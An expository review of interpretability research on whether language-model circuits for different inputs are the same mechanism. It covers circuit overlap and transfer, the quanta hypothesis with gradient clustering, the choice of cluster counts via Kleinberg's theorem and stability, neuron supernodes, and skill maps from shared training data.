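The same example shows why the definition of the shared part matters. If four conditions' circuits contain X and the fifth contains Y, the connections common to all five, the strict core, include neither, and the signal is lost. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core on its own reaches only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also kept every connection found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models above 70M parameters, this majority core recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked.

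The strict core does contain the recognisable parts of a copying mechanism. Earlier research on transformers described copying as a two-step process. One attention head records at each position which token came before it, and a later "induction" head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer, as an induction head should.

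### How much specialisation could remain

To test the connections outside the strict core, Bayat Makou and colleagues added one band's connections to it and compared the gains in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own condition

A value of 1 means the added connections help equally on every band, and a value near 0 means they help only on their own. The values were 0.81 for Pythia-70M and 0.93–0.97 for the larger models. The added connections probably included some that several conditions share, although the paper describes them as unique to one condition. In every model the gain equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, whereas connections unique to one condition reportedly close almost none of that gap. Shared connections would be expected to help on other bands, but the high values are still good evidence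 that the whole circuits do the same job. The better evidence about the unique connections is that only about 1% of them recurred in all three searches.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remains on the circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the values they swapped in from the corrupted prompts, because it disappears when they ablate with zeros. That argument isn't very strong, since the circuits of the three largest models hardly work with zeros, which leaves little to compare. When they ablate with averages, the advantage in those three models is larger, at 5 to 7 points, but it isn't statistically significant in any model. A slight specialisation by frequency is therefore still possible. The main test also couldn't reliably detect advantages below about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

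They also ran a model on a prompt from one band, copied its residual stream at the last position into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and copying within a band worked no better. These figures come from the layer where copying worked best, which was at or near the end of the network, where the residual stream already largely contains the answer. The result therefore shows that answers from different bands end up in the same format, but not whether the model computed them in the same way.

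Frequency does affect when a prediction settles. Predictions of rare words settle 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. The cause is unclear, but the same parts could compute both kinds of prediction despite the difference in timing.

### A control with two rules and a second task

A test that never finds a difference proves little, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the token it is asked about and copy the token that followed it, as before. Under the other, it has to look up the token it is asked about in a table it memorised during training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

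Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the table, and ablating the MLP blocks there did the reverse. The ablations therefore showed, before any search for circuits, that these six models depend on different parts for the two rules. The usual procedure then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 and were 58% accurate on the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The control is an easy case because attention heads mainly handle one rule and MLP blocks mainly handle the other. Mechanisms that share most of their parts would be harder to tell apart.

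The main result also held on a second task, subject–verb agreement with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For the three bands with matched word lengths, a circuit's advantage on its own band was 0.2 to 1.9 points and was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. The majority core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, so that part of the copying result seems task-specific. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat the swaps of internal states on this task.

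The study can't detect two finer kinds of specialisation. The algorithm keeps or removes a connection at all positions in the text at once, so if two bands used the same connection at different positions, their circuits would still transfer. The circuits also don't distinguish between features inside a component, so comparing whole connections would miss differences like those Franco and colleagues found between the signals that one head receives.

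### Counting components or connections

Whether a circuit seems complete also depends on which connections outside it stay active during evaluation. Edge-level evaluation ablates every connection that the search did not select. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected at least one of them. For example, if the search selected 3 of a head's 100 outgoing connections, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 97.

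In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core scores 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the gap is 22 points. A circuit can therefore score near 100% at the source level even if its listed connections could not do the task alone. The strict core is an incomplete circuit, so these gaps don't mean that every published circuit is overrated by as much.

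Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation for comparing circuits, because the extra connections kept in source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit work on inputs where it would otherwise fail. This seems right if the claim is about particular connections. If the claim is only that certain heads and MLP blocks are enough, source-level evaluation tests exactly that, and it would be odd to call the result inflated. A researcher has to decide whether the mechanism includes particular connections or only the components before choosing how to score it.

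### How many circuits there can be

Nobody can list all the circuits that would work in a large model, but researchers can in a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

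The first approach was to find circuits and then interpret them. Of all possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each one, Méloux and colleagues assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to the neurons in every way that matched their activations. This gave 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that don't affect the output, because the search didn't require circuits to be minimal.

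The second way was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Another, with different intermediate steps, checks whether "A and not B" or "B and not A" is true. To test whether a group of neurons represents a step, Méloux and colleagues changed the neurons' activations and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They matched algorithms' steps to groups of neurons in 159 ways that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so passing the test didn't determine which algorithm the network uses.

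As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so we can't simply extrapolate the growth to them. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, although those layers were also tiny.

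Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They gave each connection an adjustable switch and trained the switches to minimise

loss = task error + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · incompleteness + λ₃ · overlap

Here incompleteness is high if the network can still do the task without the circuit, and overlap counts the connections that an earlier circuit already uses. The λs weight the terms. For indirect object identification, they obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that always preferred the right name even when every other connection was set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

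Finding two circuits that compute the same thing doesn't show that the model contains two independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit gives the right answer only when the rest of the network is inactive.

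Further results suggest that the circuits share a small core. Across twenty searches, the circuits had about 930 connections on average but only 11 in common. Requiring a connection to appear in all twenty circuits is a strict test, since one that appears in 90% of searches has only a 12% chance of passing. Yet those 11 connections reached over 90% accuracy on their own. Three of them, forming a single path from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. Most of each circuit's connections may therefore be unnecessary for choosing between the two names, and they account for most of the low overlap.

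Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they still found good circuits for each order of the names separately. So whether the path is indispensable depends on whether the two orders count as one task.

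The definition of the behaviour also affects how much circuits from different runs overlap. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between circuits from two runs was 0.06 when a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, and 0.34 when it had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. The stricter definition apparently leaves fewer ways to reproduce the behaviour.

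Chen and colleagues also offer a counting proof that such circuits must exist. They assume that each part of the network adds a fixed amount to the output, and they treat outputs that differ by less than a small tolerance as equal. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must produce the same output. If the surplus of circuits is large enough, two circuits with the same output will also have little overlap. But the proof only shows that the two circuits agree with each other, and their agreement with the full model is an additional assumption.

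The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each head and MLP block as one removable part, which makes 156 parts in GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The number of distinguishable outputs in the proof is at least 2ⁿ, where n is the number of prompts times the number of output values per prompt. With 100 prompts and two values each, that is 2²⁰⁰, which exceeds the number of circuits, so the proof guarantees nothing and the experiments are better evidence.

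### Do these results conflict with the variants that failed to transfer?

Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one variant of a task can fail on another variant, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for words of different frequencies are interchangeable. These findings are compatible because the inputs vary in different ways. Replacing one random word with another leaves the copying rule unchanged, but asking about the last box instead of the first may change how the model finds the answer. In sequence completion, the task in Rai and colleagues' study that most resembles copying, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants.

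The two studies also measure transfer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly compare a circuit's score on new inputs with its score on its own inputs. Rai and colleagues compare it with the score of the circuit found on the new inputs. The choice matters in a further experiment on Pythia-160M, in which Bayat Makou and colleagues left out the ten filler words:

| Circuit found on | Accuracy without filler words | Accuracy with filler words |
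|---|---|---|
| Prompts without filler words | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with filler words | 88.9% | 92.4% |

When the filler words return, the first circuit keeps 97% of its accuracy but is 12 points worse than the circuit found on those prompts. The 97% suggests excellent transfer, but Rai and colleagues might well have counted the 12-point gap as a failure in one direction.

Some of the frequency results look like the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare words score 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words score only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In the agreement task, where those circuits are not systematically larger, the asymmetry reverses in four of the five models. Size can't explain the transfers in Rai and colleagues' results, because all their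 circuits have the same number of connections.

### Overlap and transfer as tests of sameness

Overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. The medians in Rai and colleagues' study were close together (0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.54 to 0.55 for the rest), and individual cases show even more clearly how little one can infer from overlap:

| Conditions compared | Overlap | Do the circuits transfer? |
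|---|---|---|
| Sums of two and of three numbers (Llama) | 0.36 | Yes, both ways |
| Different word frequencies (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.37 | Nearly fully on average |
| Questions about the fourth and the last box (Qwen) | 0.48 | No, neither way |
| Copying rule and memorised table | 0.21 | No |

The pair with the highest overlap in the table fails to transfer, while pairs with clearly lower overlap succeed. One reason is that the Jaccard index gives a dispensable connection the same weight as a vital one. Another is that it depends on the model and the search. An overlap of 0.37 is almost what repeated searches on a single band give in Pythia-1.4B, but well below the 0.80 they give in Pythia-70M. Overlap becomes informative when it falls far below the baseline from repeated searches, as it did for the two rules in the control experiment (0.21 against 0.79). Even then, the low overlap may come from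 the search method, since Chen and colleagues' search produced two circuits with 4.1% overlap on a single task by penalising shared connections.

Transfer is the better test because it measures what the circuits do. A circuit that fails to transfer lacks something the other inputs require, but the search may have left that part out by accident. Rai and colleagues' limit for chance variation also doesn't account for variation between searches. That variation hardly affected accuracy in the copying task, but it could matter more in entity binding. Repeating the search several times on each variant would show whether the seven failures are stable.

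Successful transfer shows only that a circuit is enough for both sets of inputs. This can happen because the circuit contains two mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits did. Transfer also doesn't help us choose between Chen and colleagues' two circuits, since both work on the same prompts.

To find out which parts the model relies on, a researcher has to intervene in the full model, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did when they damaged the copying rule and the memorised table separately. If ablating one set of parts made Qwen fail on questions about the fourth box but not the last, and ablating another set did the reverse, that would be much stronger evidence for two mechanisms than transfer alone.

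## How the number of clusters decides what is found

Rai and colleagues could set the number of groups for their algorithm to find because they had written the variants themselves. Michaud and colleagues did not know how many to look for in 2023, when they made the first attempt to list a language model's skills without naming any beforehand.

### The quanta hypothesis

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of their size, yet some abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues explain both facts with three assumptions. Skills come in all-or-nothing units, the quanta. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one and some more. Finally, the frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law:

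p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

Here p(k) is the share of predictions that need the k-th most used quantum. Suppose that learning a quantum always lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. A network with the first n quanta still does badly on predictions that need any of the others, and adding up their frequencies gives

excess loss ∝ 1 / n^α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, so the excess loss falls as a power of size. The network learns each quantum abruptly, but the loss curve looks smooth because it averages over thousands of them.

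The formulas also link how fast the loss falls with model size to how fast the frequencies of the quanta fall, and researchers can measure the two separately. In the Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 (Michaud and colleagues left out the largest of seven models, which didn't fit the trend). The frequencies should then fall with an exponent of 1.083, which makes the most common quantum about 2.1 times as common as the next.

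If the hypothesis is right, what counts as one mechanism is a matter of fact, because a network's mechanisms are its quanta. Michaud and colleagues write that understanding a network would then amount to listing its quanta.

### One gradient for every token

To find the quanta, they compared gradients. If a model uses the same weights to predict two tokens, the gradients of those predictions should be large in the same places and point in similar directions. If it uses different weights, the gradients should hardly overlap. This is the shared-parameters criterion applied to single predictions, and the method has three steps:

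1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each predicted token, as one long vector covering the weights in the attention and MLP layers.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the angle between them.
3. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the scores as strengths of links between tokens, gives each token a few coordinates that place strongly linked tokens close together, and divides the tokens with k-means. The researcher has to supply the number of groups.

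The comparison takes a lot of computation, so Michaud and colleagues used only the smallest Pythia model they had and 10,000 tokens from the Pile. They chose tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%, since a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it. They also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text, because these are very common and the method had trouble grouping them together in early experiments. This exclusion is worrying because, given Bayat Makou and colleagues' results, copying is among the best candidates for a single mechanism in a language model.

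With 400 groups, averaging 25 tokens each, many but not all groups had a coherent theme. In one, the model predicts various numbers that continue a numerical sequence. In another, it predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited length. Michaud and colleagues also ran the method on a model trained on simple children's stories. Its groups included "time" after "Once upon a", the comma after an opening phrase such as "A few moments later", and nouns that the story had already mentioned.

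Most groups, however, consisted of predictions of the same token. Michaud and colleagues inspected them and judged that the token usually followed for a shared reason as well. The method may still cause some of this grouping. They excluded the gradients of the matrix that turns the model's internal state into output probabilities, but the gradients of all the other weights also depend on that matrix, so two predictions of "the" will have somewhat similar gradients however the model arrived at them.

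### Changing the number of groups

Michaud and colleagues say they had no way of knowing in advance how many groups to use, so they tested the hypothesis with many different numbers. For each number, they ranked the groups by size and plotted size against rank on logarithmic scales, where a power law is a straight line. The curves differed, and some were not straight. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, they measured a slope of −1.24 along the outer edge of all the curves together. The hypothesis predicts −1.08.

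They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the prediction, but also with any slope from about −1.04 to −1.44. The selection of tokens is also a problem, because group sizes in a sample of confident predictions without copying may differ a lot from how often each skill is needed in ordinary text.

The method did worse on a test with a known answer. Michaud and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with exponent 1.4. Gradients from the same puzzle were more similar on average than gradients from different ones, but the group sizes gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of −1.4. This error of 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 gap in the language model and in the opposite direction. They also clustered simulated gradients and found that the slope of a single curve depends on the number of groups,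 which is why they preferred the outer edge of the curves.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) clustered 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M without fixing the number of groups. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained weights and recorded how a measurement of each attention head varied together with the loss on each token, which gave each token one number per head. Their algorithm links every token to its nearest neighbours and searches for sets of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens.

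The clustering produced 510 groups, which clearly reflect more than the predicted token. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different group from one that marks italics, while the letters h, u and y share a group when they follow a multiplication sign as names of variables. How fine the groups are now depends on how many neighbours each token has and how few outside links a group may have. Gordon and colleagues report that reasonable changes to these settings made little difference, though other settings could change the boundaries between groups.

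When Gordon and colleagues repeated the search in larger Pythia models, they found only 241 to 358 groups, down from 510 in the original search. Under the quanta hypothesis a larger model has more skills, so either the hypothesis is wrong or the number of groups doesn't measure the number of skills. The second explanation seems more likely, because the original groups remained cohesive when the researchers measured similarity in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the larger models had not lost those patterns. The possible causes they name include noisier measurements in larger models and larger models responding to more patterns at once, which would blur the groups.

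### When a prediction needs more than one skill

Both methods put a token in at most one group. For skills, this works only if each prediction depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene, and say it is "likely unrealistic" to assume that all their tokens are monogenic. They hoped that tokens with very low loss would more often be monogenic, but this is only an intuition, since a token that needs five quanta will also have a low loss once the model has learned all five.

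Suppose two quanta use different weights, so that their gradients are perpendicular. Some tokens need only the first, some only the second, and some need both equally. The gradient of a token that needs both has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the pure types, while the pure types have a similarity of 0 to each other. With two clusters, the mixed tokens have to be grouped with one of the pure types, and the similarities give no reason to choose one over the other. With three, the mixed tokens form their own group, which looks like a third skill. If there are ten quanta and every token needs exactly two, there are 45 possible pairs, so a perfect clustering would return up to 45 groups, none of which would be a quantum. The sizes of the groups would then measure how common the combinations are.

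Gradual improvement on a token doesn't have to mean that several quanta contribute. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption, and that it may be simpler to treat learning as smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) provides some evidence that smooth improvement can hide discrete steps. It splits the loss on each token during training into contributions from different directions in weight space, and some of these contributions change abruptly while the token's total loss falls smoothly. Clustering the total losses revealed only one simple skill, continuing nouns that consist of several tokens, while clustering the separate contributions revealed a similar skill and several others. But the method searches for abrupt changes, so it can't show that everything a model learns is discrete.

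The hypothesis also treats the quanta as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this leaves out how skills depend on one another and combine, and Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic.

### Six tokens and three answers

Even if every token depended on one skill and the gradients had no noise, the number of groups could still be undetermined. In a set of six predicted tokens, for example, tokens 1 and 2 might continue numbered lists, 3 and 4 might continue lists of months, and 5 and 6 might close brackets. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair, 0.5 between a list number and a month, and 0.1 between a bracket and either of the other kinds. A researcher links any two tokens whose similarity exceeds a cut-off and counts each linked group as one mechanism.

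| Cut-off | Groups | Possible description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | list numbers; months; brackets |
| 0.3 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | ordered sequences; brackets |
| 0.05 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | tokens that the earlier text determines |

The same measurements give one, two or three mechanisms, depending on the number of clusters. Every row has a sensible description, so we can't choose between the rows by asking whether the groups make sense to a person.

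If we choose the division that survives the widest range of cut-offs, the number of groups depends on the scale we use for similarity, and the gradients don't determine which scale to use. Three groups appear for any cosine cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, and two groups for any from 0.1 to 0.5, so the ranges are equally wide. If we measure angles instead, the range for three groups is wider (34 degrees against 24). On a logarithmic scale of cosine similarity, the range for two groups is wider.

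### Flat groups, hierarchies and overlapping groups

A flat partition puts every token in exactly one group, so it can represent only separate skills. It hides either the relation between list numbers and months or the difference between them. A hierarchy can represent nesting because it keeps all three rows of the table, with the two small groups inside a larger one. However, the tokens and the parts of the model that process them can nest in opposite directions. If the model continues months with its general machinery for sequences plus some extra parts, the month tokens are a subset of the sequence tokens, but the parts used for months are a superset of those used for sequences in general.

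A hierarchy can't represent partial overlap. A token that continues a numbered list inside brackets may need both the sequence skill and the bracket skill, but in a hierarchy it can't belong to both unless one contains the other. The method has to let each token belong to several clusters, as Rosser's decomposition of training gradients does.

Sparse autoencoders also let a token belong to several groups at once. These small networks learn to rewrite a model's internal signals as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and several features are usually active on the same token. Gordon and colleagues found a matching feature for 259 of their 510 groups, using autoencoders trained on a somewhat larger model, Pythia-70M. They warn against reading much into the figure, because a token that fits several patterns may have been grouped for one of them and matched to a feature for another.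 Allowing overlap still leaves open how fine the groups should be, since a larger dictionary tends to produce narrower features (feature splitting).

None of these formats can represent composition, because similarity between tokens is symmetric, while "uses the output of" has a direction. Gordon and colleagues recover a kind of direction from the text itself by linking one group to another when tokens from the first often appear in the context of tokens from the second. In web pages, for example, the links run from the opening bracket of a tag to its name, its attributes and then the closing tag. These links show the order in which the patterns occur, but the mechanism that predicts a closing tag may not use anything that the mechanism for the opening tag computed.

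### Kleinberg's theorem

Is there a rule that would always pick the right number of groups? Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered all functions that take the distances between a set of points and return a flat partition. He asked for three properties:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
- **Richness:** for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
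- **Consistency:** if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the partition doesn't change.

No clustering function can have scale invariance, richness and consistency once there are at least two points. Richness means that some set of distances D puts all the points in one group, and another set E leaves every point on its own. If we multiply every distance in E by a small enough positive number, each falls below the corresponding distance in D. Scale invariance means that every point is still on its own. But we could also have reached these distances by starting from D and shrinking distances within its single group, so consistency means that all the points must be together, which is a contradiction.

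A clustering rule can have any two of the three properties, and common rules each lack one. A rule that fixes the number of groups at, say, 400 lacks richness, because it can never return 399. A rule with a fixed distance cut-off lacks scale invariance. Setting the cut-off at some fraction of the largest distance gives a rule that has richness and scale invariance but lacks consistency.

The theorem covers only functions whose only input is the distances between items and whose output is a flat partition. An interpretability researcher can also intervene in the network, or use a method that returns a whole hierarchy. The theorem doesn't show that a network has no correct division, or that all divisions are equally good. Scale invariance matters little for gradients, since doubling every angle between them isn't a change of units. A researcher can give it up and use a cut-off, but the theorem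 doesn't determine where to set it.

Consistency is also open to doubt. Suppose that tokens 1 to 4 all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another and that the method puts them in one group. If the similarity within each of the two pairs then rises to 0.9, distances inside the group have only shrunk, so consistency still requires a single group, although the tokens now form two tight pairs. *Clustering Redemption* objects to the condition because such a change can alter the natural number of groups. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that the impossibility is largely an artefact of Kleinberg's set-up. When they place similar conditions on measures of a partition's quality, instead of on the function that selects a partition, the conditions no longer contradict each other, though somebody still has to choose the measure.

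### Stability and prediction as ways to choose

A popular way to choose the number of groups is to repeat the clustering on new samples and see which number gives the same groups each time. With too many groups, the algorithm has to split a real group, and where it splits may change from sample to sample. With too few, it has to merge real groups, and which ones it merges may change too. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory behind this idea.

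In theory, a clustering can be stable even when it has the wrong number of clusters. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, prove that with enough data a large class of algorithms is stable whenever a single partition scores best on the algorithm's own objective. Instability typically requires a symmetry in the data that makes several partitions tie. In one of their examples, half the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. K-means with three groups is unstable because splitting the left cluster is as good as splitting the right one. If the right cluster has slightly more points, splitting it is the single best solution, and three groups are stable although there are two clusters. On points spread evenly along a line, every number of groups is stable. Ben-David and colleagues get similar results for spectral clustering, the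 method that Michaud and colleagues used.

Stability can still rule out some numbers of groups. Dividing the six tokens into four groups would require splitting one of three equally tight pairs, and the pair that was split would vary from sample to sample. But one, two and three groups would all recur, so stability can't settle the choice in the table.

Predicting something new can also justify a division. If the model takes a small training step on one token, the loss on another falls roughly in proportion to the similarity of their gradients. Suppose a researcher has to predict these drops in loss for new tokens that follow the same pattern as the six, knowing only whether two tokens share a group. The best predictions are then the average similarity within groups and the average between groups. Over the 15 pairs of tokens, the squared errors add up to 0.43 with three groups, 0.27 with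 two and 1.49 with one.

So two groups are best for this purpose, regardless of which descriptions sound natural. The best number can change with the purpose. If the aim is only to predict which tokens will improve almost as much as the one in training, using three groups produces no errors, while using two produces several. A hierarchy with all three levels would predict every improvement exactly. The gap statistic, which compares the clustering with that of featureless data, serves yet another purpose.

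### Grouping neurons instead of inputs

Researchers face the same choice when they cluster parts of the network. Those who trace circuits through individual neurons often end up with hundreds of neurons, which they sort by hand into "supernodes" with similar roles. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this step, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers chose the sets of prompts, which included questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", but did not fix the neurons' roles in advance.

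For each MLP neuron in a circuit, the researchers computed how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each of the model's five most likely answers. They compared neurons on each of these two lists of numbers separately, then combined the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either similarity is low. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18 but an ordinary average of 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore get a low combined similarity. The researchers then used spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups, choosing the number of groups by hand.

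Arora and colleagues tested 16 and 64 groups on the questions about capitals. One of their measures, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group are much closer to each other than to the nearest other group. It was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so the neurons were not well separated in either case. Another version of the algorithm reached 0.27 with 64 groups, but its groups varied much more in size and more often mixed neurons with opposite effects. Arora and colleagues consider very unequal sizes a defect because one huge group would dominate the analysis. Michaud and colleagues, who grouped tokens, expected very unequal sizes because some skills are much more common than others.

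With 64 groups, they switched off one group at a time by setting its neurons to zero. On the Dallas question the model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%:

| Group switched off (label) | Likeliest answer | Next likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas, 93.4% | Oklahoma, 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| Capital city initiation | Austin, 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
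| Not southern capitals | Austin, 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

A language model wrote the labels, and here they fit the effects well. Without the first group, the model names the state instead of its capital. Without the second, it no longer identifies the right state. Switching off almost any of the other groups tested on this question left "Austin" between 94% and 97%. On a question whose answer is Sacramento, switching off the first group also makes the model name the state, "California". But switching off the group for Los Angeles and California, the counterpart of the Dallas group, has little effect there, and the model still answers "Sacramento" 89% of the time.

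These ablations show that some groups have distinct effects on the output, which similarity scores alone could not show, but they don't show that 64 is the right number of groups. The groups "capital city first token" and "capital city initiation" both respond mainly to the word "capital" and promote the names of capitals. On the Dallas question, switching off either one moves the answer from Austin towards Texas, though by very different amounts. With fewer groups, the two might well have been counted as one mechanism. To test whether they do the same job, a researcher could switch off both together and compare the result with the separate effects, or look for questions that depend on one but not the other.

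For a second set of prompts, Arora and colleagues chose 20 groups. In the original prompt, a hurried user has five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Switching off another group with a similar label, "medication safety deflection", lowered the share of harmful answers to zero. Merging the two groups because of their similar labels would have combined neurons with opposite effects on the model's advice.

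## Grouping by what the same training data teaches

Under the shared-data criterion, two abilities belong together if training on examples of one also improves the other. A researcher can test this by training a model on examples of the first ability and measuring whether its loss on the second also falls, without looking inside the network.

### Which skills help which

In *Skill-it!*, Chen and colleagues used tests of this kind to draw a map of skills. An arrow runs from skill 1 to skill 2 if a model can learn skill 2 from an equal mixture of both with no more data in total than it needs when trained on skill 2 alone. The test is strict because only half of the mixture is about skill 2. In one example, a model spent a quarter of its training on writing questions in Spanish and the rest on writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages. Its final loss on writing Spanish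 questions was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on that task.

The number of arrows depended on how Chen and colleagues grouped the data. When they treated the types of instruction in one dataset as skills, 97.4% of the possible arrows appeared. The figure was 3.9% when the skills were sources of legal text, and 42.7% when they were task categories in a third dataset. They count only the intermediate case as a meaningful set of skills. A nearly complete map could mean that the skills support each other, but a random division of the data also produces one, because every group then contains a bit of everything. So the groups have to be chosen before the test can show how they relate.

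Testing every pair of skills also takes many training runs. For larger sets of skills, Chen and colleagues trained a model briefly on each skill alone and recorded which other skills' losses fell. If the training is brief enough, the gradients determine which losses fall.

### What one training step does

Suppose a model takes one step of gradient descent on example y. Its weights change from θ to θ − ηg(y), where η is the learning rate and g(y) is the gradient of the loss on y. (Here g points towards higher loss, so subtracting it lowers the loss.) A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives the effect on another example x:

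change in loss on x = −η g(x)·g(y) + ½η² g(y)ᵀH(x)g(y) + …

H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, which describes how g(x) changes as the weights move. When η is small, the second term hardly matters, and the change in the loss on x is approximately minus the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. The inner product multiplies the gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so a weight contributes only if it affects the loss on both examples. To first order, then, training on y can lower the loss on x only through weights that both depend on, so grouping by shared data agrees with grouping by shared parameters. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, apply the same formula to the average gradient over all the training data and conclude that examples which need the same missing computation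 reinforce one another's updates.

In the invented network with English and French prompts, all six weights equal 1, so every right answer has a strength of 1. A step with η = 0.1 that strengthens A, the English plural, raises a and q₁ to 1.1. A's strength rises to 1.21 and the strength of D, the French plural, rises to 1.1, while B and C stay at 1. The inner products predict gains of 0.2 for A and 0.1 for D, and the extra 0.01 for A comes from the second term. By this test A belongs with D, as it does when answers are grouped by shared parameters.

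Even to first order, the criterion doesn't always sort abilities into groups, because training on one example can help with two others that have no effect on each other. This is similar to a token that needs two quanta.

### Where shared data and shared parameters part

The two textbooks paired A with C, although training on A doesn't improve C. That grouping uses a looser version of the criterion, which requires only that the same documents teach both abilities. The first textbook's gradient is the sum of the gradients for A and C, and the second's is the sum of those for B and D. The two sums have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which comes entirely from the links between A and D and between B and C. Those links can't be identified from the sums alone. If A and C always occur together, no analysis of whole-document gradients can separate them.

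Over more than one step, training can also help in ways that the first inner product does not show. Suppose that r₁, the weight for French plurals, starts at 0 instead of 1. A step on A then leaves D at 0, and their inner product is 0. But the step raises a to 1.1, so the next step on D raises its strength to 0.121, instead of the 0.1 it would reach without training on A. Training on A has made D easier to learn without immediately improving it. The arrows in *Skill-it!* can reflect this kind of help because they depend on how much data is needed to learn a skill.

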